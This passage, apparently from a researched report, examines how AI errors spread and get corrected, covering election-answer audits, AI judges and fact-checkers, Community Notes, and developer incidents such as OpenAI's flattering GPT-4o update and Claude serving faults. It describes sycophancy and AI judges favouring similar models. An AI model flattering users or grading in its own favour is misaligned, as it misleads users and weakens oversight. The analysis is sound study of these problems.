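Election questions allow a direct comparison between famous falsehoods and local details. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. For each of ten US states, the researchers asked 15 ordinary questions, such as how to vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

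In English, the models refuted the misleading claims in 91 percent of answers, but only 71 percent of their answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. An audit that tested only known falsehoods would have made the models look much more reliable than they were for a voter with a practical question.

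De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models did well on old fraud claims because journalists had covered and debunked them so often. The models had more trouble with vaguer claims. For example, only one of the six models refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting and returning other voters' ballots) in North Carolina.

The models shared some of the local errors. If an Arizona election office can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave an outdated limit of five business days after Election Day instead of the five calendar days that applied to the 2026 elections. Counting from November 3, a voter relying on the outdated limit would have expected a deadline of Tuesday, November 10, but the actual deadline was Sunday, November 8. Every model also generated the false claim, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania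 election officials could reject a mail ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope.

Other errors depended on the model. In Ohio, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 83 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent. In Arizona the gap was only 23 percentage points, and no model scored above 70 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues think that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information on Arizona, whereas in Ohio some models were better than others. Asking a second chatbot would therefore often have helped a voter in Ohio, but in Arizona the second chatbot would probably have repeated the old deadline.

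The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In Utah, voters must write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by verifying the signature. When asked about this rule directly, the models mentioned the signature fallback in 10 of 12 answers. When asked about voting by mail more generally, they mentioned the digits in 9 of 36 answers and explained the fallback in only 4 of those. A fact-checker who asks the direct question could conclude that the models explain the rule, even though most voters ask the general question and would rarely be told about the fallback.

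The study can't show how many errors were individual, because the researchers asked each model each question once per language. For example, Meta's model gave Election Day as November 4 in two answers, but the study can't show how many users would have seen that date. The researchers also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average.

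Other studies from 2026 report very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 7 to 8 percent of answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in autumn 2025, but none in 402 responses the following winter. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of election answers. The Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and counted how often they named the wrong congressional district.

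| Reported by | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United | Any verifiable factual error | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or wrong answer, in English | 12% |
| Bot Mutiny | Outdated or wrong answer about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Law | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |

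The differences probably reflect the questions more than any trend. States United asked simple questions, such as the date of the general election, and many of Google's responses contained only links, so they had little that could be wrong. Answers without factual errors could still leave voters badly informed. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 89 percent of the time. Across the written answers from both services, the lists were incomplete every time for Arizona but only 44 percent of the time for Pennsylvania.

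The 48 percent error rate mentioned earlier for AI voter guides is, according to Schaul and Duncan, the share that failed to say which congressional district the address was in. Leaving out the district is unhelpful, but it doesn't give the voter a false belief. Of the guides that did name a district, 22 percent got it wrong, or about 11 percent of all the guides.

With the Post's method, outsiders can find local errors without waiting for a complaint. Every address has a known district, so reporters could test the whole country and check the answers. A national fact-checker would rarely hear about an error that affects one rural county, but a test of every county will often find it. The method works only where every case has an official answer, so it can't be used for most questions about a user's own life.

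Some of the local errors had a single source. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner fixed the page after hearing from the Post. Anyone who traces an error to its source can stop it from misleading more people, even if they never find the people already misled.

Voters can also avoid errors of either kind by going to the official election website, and nobody has to discover an error before giving them this advice. But chatbots don't give it consistently. ChatGPT mentioned a state's election site in 39 percent of the responses that States United collected. For questions about the nearest polling place, it did so 88 percent of the time, probably because it couldn't work out the answer itself. Most of the guides the Post collected included a warning or a pointer to official tools,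 but often below hundreds of words of confident, partly false text. Jevin West of the University of Washington told Schaul and Duncan that such disclaimers have limited effect.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Online communities can correct an AI error only if it appears where members can see it. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, anyone can comment on a wrong answer, and later readers can see the comment. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets no such comments. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites and on mathematics forums. Access to ChatGPT was limited in Russia and China, and it was less useful for mathematics at the time.

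The researchers found no significant change in the quality of posts, as judged by users' votes, so the site didn't lose only its worst ones. The lost questions may still have mattered less if most were simple ones that the site had already answered. But programmers now settle more of their questions in private, where a wrong answer reaches fewer people who might recognise it.

Wikipedia's editors see AI errors when someone pastes them into an article. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages that plainly came from a chatbot without human review. Signs include text addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. Some invented references are easy to catch because the last digit of a book's ISBN is calculated from the others, so a random number will fail the check nine times out of ten.

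These signs work for individual errors as well as shared ones, because an editor can recognise unchecked AI text without having seen the same mistake before. They don't help with a false statement in a well-written paragraph that cites a real book. To catch that, an editor has to read the book or know the subject.

Most made-up references are probably individual errors, but they can become shared. A model may give several researchers the same plausible title by a well-known author, or one researcher may copy it from another's reference list. Each new citation makes the work look more real to the next reader. But once a librarian has established that the work doesn't exist, a single search for its title can find every paper that cites it, whereas invented titles that appear only once have to be found separately.

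A correction on Wikipedia can also reach chatbot users. Wikipedia supplied 12.3 percent of the links in the AI answers that States United collected, and it was the most common source for questions about candidates. An editor who adds a missing candidate may therefore improve the answers of several chatbots. But if an AI error gets into Wikipedia and editors miss it, chatbots can repeat it to users and cite Wikipedia as the source.

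### Thousands of programs with the same flaw

In public communities, many copies of one AI mistake can look like independent confirmation. Software engineers faced this problem in October 2026, after the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, fixed serious security flaws. Within hours, people had published thousands of programs that supposedly showed how an attack would work.

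Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, reported that the programs did not work against an ordinary PHP installation. Many succeeded only because their test set-up contained an extra weakness that most real websites don't have. So many people are unlikely to have made this odd choice independently, and Taylor argues that AI models such as Claude made it for them.

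A reader who counted the programs would have thought that thousands of people had confirmed an easy attack. If most of those people had relied on the same few models, there were far fewer independent confirmations. Taylor wrote only ten hours after the announcement and inferred that AI was involved because the programs were similar, without asking the people who wrote them. About a week later, Adrian Sanabria, who was also following the case, wrote that none of the public programs appeared to work yet, although two security firms reportedly had unreleased versions that did.

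The shared mistake was easier to discover because the programs were public. Taylor could compare them and see that they repeated the same peculiar step. Anyone could run a program against an ordinary installation and see it fail. If the same people had instead asked a chatbot in private whether the attack was easy, nobody could have seen how similar the answers were.

The flaws themselves were real. International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026) reported that hackers were exploiting them by October 30, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Anyone who took the broken programs as proof that PHP was safe would also have been wrong.

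## What happens when the checkers use the same AI

A programmer who doubted one of those PHP programs could have asked an AI model to check it. If that model made the same mistake about the flaw as the model that wrote the program, it would probably have approved the code. Checkers can catch only the errors they don't share, and both views of AI errors depend on this. People who think individual errors are harder to correct assume that somebody will recognise a shared error once enough people have seen it, while those who think shared errors are harder expect many of the checkers to make the same mistake.

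Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model checks every answer, and somebody corrects each error it finds. If the two models' errors are independent and the checker misses 10 percent of the first model's errors, 10 wrong answers remain, or 1 percent of the total. If their errors are correlated and the checker misses 60 percent, 60 wrong answers remain, or 6 percent.

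The 60 percent is a pessimistic assumption. In the earlier example of two correlated models, the second repeated only 28 of the first one's 100 errors. But a checker that reads an answer before judging it may also accept errors it wouldn't have made itself. A developer could easily overlook the problem, because a checker that misses 10 percent of people's mistakes in a test might miss far more of a similar model's mistakes.

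Checking also changes which errors are left. Suppose the checker shares 62.5 percent of the first model's errors, and misses 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. It will miss 60 percent overall, and shared errors will make up about 94 percent of those that remain. A reader who asks a third, similar model about one of these shared errors may well get another confirmation.

### Models that grade other models

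Developers often have one model, called a judge, grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this practice with their multiple-choice data. They used each company's most accurate model as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

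Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 50 of those 80 and wrong on everything else. On 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, or 60 percent, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge accepts those 12 answers, so it gives the model a score of 62 instead of 50. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including all of the judge's 80. The judge marks ten of its right answers wrong and, at the same 60 percent rate, accepts six of its ten wrong ones, for a score of 86 instead of 90.

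Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour similar models when they read written answers. For this they developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of similarity that allows for the models' accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

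Observed agreement is how often the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would pick the same option if they spread their wrong answers evenly. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions would both be right 49 percent of the time and pick the same wrong option 3 percent of the time, so their chance agreement is 52 percent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 76 percent of questions, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, which gives a CAPA of 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. As with simpler measures, tempting wrong options can inflate the score.

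Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and CAPA. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since an accurate model will resemble a good judge. But after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent against 41. Both models' scores from the judge were far above their multiple-choice accuracy, which suggests that the judge accepted many wrong answers. These models are now old, and the experiment can't prove that similarity caused the favouritism.

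More recent judges have the same problem. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 percent of cases correctly, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine equally accurate independent judges. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

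Switching to another type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper kind of AI judge. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity

On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask the chatbot Grok or Perplexity whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. They compared the two chatbots' ratings with each other and, for 100 posts, with ratings by human fact-checkers.

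| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human fact-checkers | 64.0% |
| Perplexity and a human fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Grok and a human fact-checker | 54.5% |
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |

These figures don't measure accuracy, since even the professionals disagreed on more than a third of ratings. The gap between chatbots and people may also be smaller than the table shows. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites revised results from the same research, based on 188 posts. In those results, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent.

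Grok and Perplexity agreed with each other no more than they agreed with people. One would expect more agreement between them if they shared many errors that people don't make. The comparison is rough because the last row covers different posts. Still, on 13.6 percent of the posts that both chatbots rated, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a user who asked both would have learned that at least one was wrong. Grok's errors can also vary from one request to the next. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok gave conflicting answers about the war.

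But the two chatbots did share at least one consequential error. During the same conflict, a false story spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X, which users were consulting as fact-checkers, also rated it true. Someone who heard the story from one chatbot and checked it with another could easily have become more confident in it.

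In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. A wrong AI fact-check might be just as persuasive. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Participants' responses also depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. If supporters of each party consult only the chatbot their party favors, they will rarely notice when the two chatbots disagree.

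The strongest argument for AI checkers is that they can check so much. No newsroom has time to correct thousands of individual errors, whereas Grok usually replies within seconds. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026. Only 3.3 percent displayed a correction written through X's volunteer program, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that did. A second model is also unlikely to invent the same birthday or book title as the first, so AI checkers should be good at catching individual errors. However, the requests to Grok were about public posts. A false answer in a private chat gets this kind of check only if the user asks for one or the developer builds it in.

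Other users in a conversation on X can see Grok's replies, as *Asking Grok* (2026) notes, and so can check them. But only 30.4 percent of the answers that Wack and Warren analysed named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which a reader can't easily check.

### AI-written Community Notes

X's volunteer program, Community Notes, lets users write short corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes.

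Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all scored the AI notes higher on average. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, but the program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human notes.

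Raters can find a note helpful even if it is false. When they found fault with a note, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. They preferred the AI notes mainly for their sources and neutral language. But they were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

AI programs now write many of the Community Notes that X displays. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of displayed notes, according to the publication Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer, based mainly on Grok, wrote 52 percent of them in June. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which built the writer. On 42 percent of posts with a displayed note, only AI programs had proposed one.

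One model can therefore supply several checks that look separate. A reader might ask Grok about a post and then see a note that Grok drafted and other Grok-based models screened. Some human writers also rely on Grok, and 2.6 percent of the human-written notes Li and Bakker studied linked to it. If Grok is wrong about the subject, all of these checks may repeat its mistake.

Human raters still decide which notes X displays, and they stop some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review gives examples in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). One AI note placed a September 2025 event "after Trump's presidency ended", and raters kept the note off the site. Another wrongly claimed that a new video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved that note either, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that was later deleted.

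This safeguard depends on people continuing to take part and not simply asking Grok how to vote. Indicator described research estimating that the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings fell in the three months after Grok joined X. More recent data are less worrying. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable from September 2025 to March 2026 as AI notes multiplied.

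### Evidence from outside the model

An AI checker can regain some independence if it works from evidence that people have already verified. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. They scored how well the models matched PolitiFact's ratings, giving each point on the scale equal weight, with 1 as a perfect score. Without help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and step-by-step reasoning added little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233 percent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

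This result is less impressive because every summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries each model received included the right one 98 percent of the time, so the model often only had to find the verdict and copy it. The experiment shows that AI can usefully pass on a human fact-check, but not that it can replace one. It also didn't test breaking news, where there may be no fact-check to copy. When Full Fact questioned models just before publishing its own checks, they described AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official.

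If every chatbot relied on PolitiFact, they would all repeat its mistakes. Those mistakes would at least be public, and PolitiFact could correct each one in a single place.

Primary sources, such as laws, court records and raw data, help when many reports repeat one another. Perplexity's account defended the cargo plane story by citing "multiple credible reports", but reports that copy the same false story are no more independent than copies of the same model. A checker could have checked the flight data instead. AI can do some of this checking. Before SpaceXAI's program submits a note on a post with a picture or video, a Grok-based filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. This tests the note against evidence from outside the model, though Grok still has to interpret that evidence correctly.

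Human review works best when it includes cases where the AIs agree, since reviewers would otherwise miss the shared errors. Suppose the checker in the example at the start of this section approves every right answer. If its errors are correlated with the first model's, it approves 960 answers, 60 of them wrong. A person who reviewed 200 of these at random would find about 12 errors, compared with about two if the checker were independent. A fairly small sample can thus reveal that the checker shares the model's errors, even if nobody suspected any particular answer. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. Reviewers should judge each answer before they see the AI's verdict, since otherwise they may simply adopt it.

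## Whether developers can repair errors for everyone at once

A reviewer who finds 12 wrong answers in a sample can correct those 12, while the developer can change the model's answers for everyone who asks from then on. This is perhaps the best reason to think shared errors are easier to correct. But the developer first has to learn of the error and find its cause, and some causes are outside any one company's control.

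### What a developer can change

Developers can usually make the quickest repair by changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. They can also adjust filters, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers. If a chatbot repeats a false story from a website, its developer can stop it from searching that site. Changing the model itself takes longer. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can look up the one that holds a wrong date. The developer has to train the model further or go back to an earlier version.

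A narrow repair can miss other forms of the same error. When Google removed two summaries about liver tests, slightly different questions still produced them. A broad repair, however, can block true information. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran about 3,100 Wikipedia pages through the filter that ChatGPT appears to use. The filter flagged 2.4 percent of them, mostly for violence. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A filter applies to every user, so a badly designed one creates errors that all users share.

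Even a perfect repair doesn't change what people already believe. If a developer completely removed the error that misled about 19,600 people in the earlier illustration, about 1,400 of them would still be misled after a year. The developer could correct people's beliefs sooner by searching its records for users who received the false answer and writing to them, which a newspaper can't do. But it may have no way to reach people who weren't logged in.

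A company can also repair only its own products. Five of six models gave an outdated limit for fixing a mail ballot in Arizona, and fixing one of them would not have fixed the other four. Correcting a web page that all five relied on would have done more.

Developers can reduce individual errors without identifying them. When Google upgraded the model behind its AI Overviews, the error rate on one benchmark fell from 15 to 9 percent. Training a model to answer "I don't know" could prevent thousands of invented birthdays. This weakens the case that individual errors are harder to correct, at least for future users. But these changes don't help people who were already given a wrong birthday, because the developer doesn't know who they are.

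### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), usage data and user feedback had convinced the company by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

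The problem came from training, in which a model writes answers, the developer scores them using several signals, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

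OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. More trial users would probably have made the company more confident, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same difficulty when users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that had misled them.

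OpenAI's update gave users the same flattering model but not necessarily the same falsehood, so a single fact-checking article could not have corrected them all. OpenAI could remove much of the common cause by restoring the old version. In its account, the company mentions no effort to contact people who had already acted on the advice. Withdrawing the update also did not end sycophancy, which later models still show when users hold a misconception.

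### Three faults in Claude

A fault that reaches only some users can take much longer to find. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8 percent of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent on August 31. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service hardly noticed, because the share there never exceeded 0.18 percent.

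Two more faults appeared around August 25. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. A change to the software that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware. This fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. If it removed "Canberra" in the earlier example, the user would get "Sydney". Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

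Users complained about different things at different times. InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, quotes Anthropic as writing that these reports "didn't point to any single cause".

The routing made the reports more confusing because it was "sticky": once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 16 percent of requests go wrong and everybody sends ten messages. If each message were routed at random, 83 percent of users would get at least one bad answer, and almost nobody would get ten. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 16 percent of users would get ten bad answers and the rest would get none. Those 16 percent might conclude that Claude had become much worse, while most people they asked would say it was fine. Repeating the question in the same conversation wouldn't help them, but asking a friend to try it probably would.

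Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Faults that affect only a small share of requests are also hard to detect from a test score. If a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right but only 45 percent on a faulty server, sending 0.8 percent of requests to that server lowers its overall score by 0.36 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 0.95 points, which would hide the drop. The test would need about 28,000 questions before the drop was twice as large as the chance variation. If 16 percent of requests went to the faulty server, the score would fall by 7.2 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test used the same servers as the public. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

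Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked examples they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

An earlier repair had also hidden one of the faults. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem in which the most likely token occasionally went missing. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed the deeper fault. In the incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults, though these reports helped only after somebody had pooled them.

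### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. On March 26, to save users money, it began deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user returned after an hour's break. This was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company told the models to keep comments between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

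Symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's engineers again had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. They couldn't reproduce the deletion bug at first because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which hid the bug in most sessions. The faulty code had passed both human and AI review. When Anthropic later gave the code to two of its models along with enough context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

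The table compares these faults with the GPT-4o update. The last column shows how many days passed between each fault's appearance and its repair or withdrawal.

| Fault | Who could be affected | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | All ChatGPT users of the model | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 0.8 to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 |
| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | Some requests to three models | 8 |
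| Most likely token missing | Some requests to two or three models | 10–18 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Users who kept the default setting | 34 |
| Claude Code's reasoning deleted | Users who returned after an hour's break | 15 |
| Word limits in Claude Code | All Claude Code users of three models | 4 |

The two faults that reached every user of the model or tool were gone within five days, while most of those that reached only some users took one to four weeks to fix. The reduced reasoning doesn't fit this pattern. It applied to most users and lasted longest, but Anthropic had introduced it deliberately and announced it, so the delay came from deciding whether it was a mistake. The quick removal of the word limits is also weak evidence for the pattern, because engineers were already investigating complaints when they found the problem. Weeks of tests before release had shown no harm,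 and only a broader set revealed a 3 percent drop on one test.

Most of these faults made answers worse in ways users could see, such as broken code or stray Thai characters. A fault that gave 0.8 percent of users a plausible but false drug dose would produce fewer complaints and might last much longer. Outsiders also depend on the companies for most of these details. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open about the Claude Code problems, pointing to its published explanation. That explanation is unusually detailed, but users waited weeks for it.

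### Finding errors inside single conversations

Developers can look for errors that nobody reports, because they have access to users' conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this with AI classifiers and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 760 of every million Claude conversations. Classifiers can measure how common a problem is, but they are much less suited to correcting individual users. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it will flag 684 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so a message to every flagged user would be mistaken about 94 percent of the time. Developers can instead have people review a sample of the flagged conversations, find out what the real cases have in common and change the model.

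A developer could look for factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, by comparing answers given to different users, who normally can't see each other's answers. If a chatbot has given a thousand people different dates for the same event, a program could find the contradiction in the company's records. This would be a noise audit of real conversations. It would miss questions that only one person has asked, unless the developer asked them again.

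Whether developers look for such errors depends on their priorities. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and less to decide whether to release a model. It promised to treat these problems as reasons to delay a release. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, the kind of conversation in which individual errors are hardest for outsiders to see.

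Outsiders can't easily check what developers find, since they would need the same private conversations. As a partial solution, Anthropic ran a pilot that gave outside research partners access to data. The partners chose their own questions and may publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic reviewed the data before sharing it and may review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people misuse its models. This is better than no access, but other researchers still can't repeat the work without Anthropic's permission.

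### What AI Watchman records

Outsiders can also question the models themselves and keep the answers. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of the same Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and records how often they refuse. In 2025, a round of questions took about ten days, so the system queried the models every two weeks and only OpenAI's filter every week. Metaxa and Engler now describe its queries as weekly.

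The study found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, just as Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication. But each percentage is based on only about ten pages that the researchers chose, and the increase on abortion came from two of them.

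Dai and colleagues requested each page only once per round, so some changes could have been due to chance. They therefore tested several pages on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but they could only speculate about why.

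Repeating every question would be expensive for a university research group, though not for an AI company. Dai and colleagues estimate that a year of weekly rounds with one request per page would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees. Repeating each request 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, would raise that to roughly $170,000 to $360,000.

AI Watchman measures refusals, so it doesn't show whether a model gives false answers to ordinary questions. It also doesn't count every false answer it elicits. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan in April 2025, the model instead stated that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China", which the system doesn't count as a refusal. It would almost certainly have missed the flattering GPT-4o as well, since a flattering model can still repeat a Wikipedia page, and the update lasted less time than a round of questions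 takes. The researchers also query the models without a personal account or stored memories, and only imitate ChatGPT by combining a model with the filter. The approach would detect shared factual errors better if the researchers replaced the Wikipedia texts with questions that have known answers. They could then see when a developer repaired an error and whether it came back.

### Errors in the training text

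Some shared errors survive because they are in the text that many companies use for training. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two 1950s papers printed in columns. Digitising software joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. The phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

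Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the old papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied it, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. The likely source is Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that many AI companies train on it, which could explain why models from competing companies share the error. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the organisation behind Common Crawl deliberately does little to clean the data and leaves that to the people who use it.

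The test began with half a sentence from a 1950s bacteriology paper, which few people would use to start a conversation. It therefore shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it unprompted.

A developer could delete every page containing the phrase before training a new model, but this would also delete the articles that explain why it is nonsense. A filter on the model's answers would similarly block explanations when somebody asked what the phrase meant. Either repair would cover only one company's models, and neither would change papers already in print, which may become training text.

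The phrase is at least easy to find. A Russian chemist noticed it in a paper and reported it in November 2022. Another volunteer then found more examples with a simple search. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes a program that now searches 130 million articles every week for it and other signs of fraud. Invented references are harder to find this way because most of them differ. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an analysis that found fabricated references in one in 277 papers from 2026 in the medical database PubMed. Made-up people may be easier to find if models reuse the same names. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on non-existent researchers in the academic record with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

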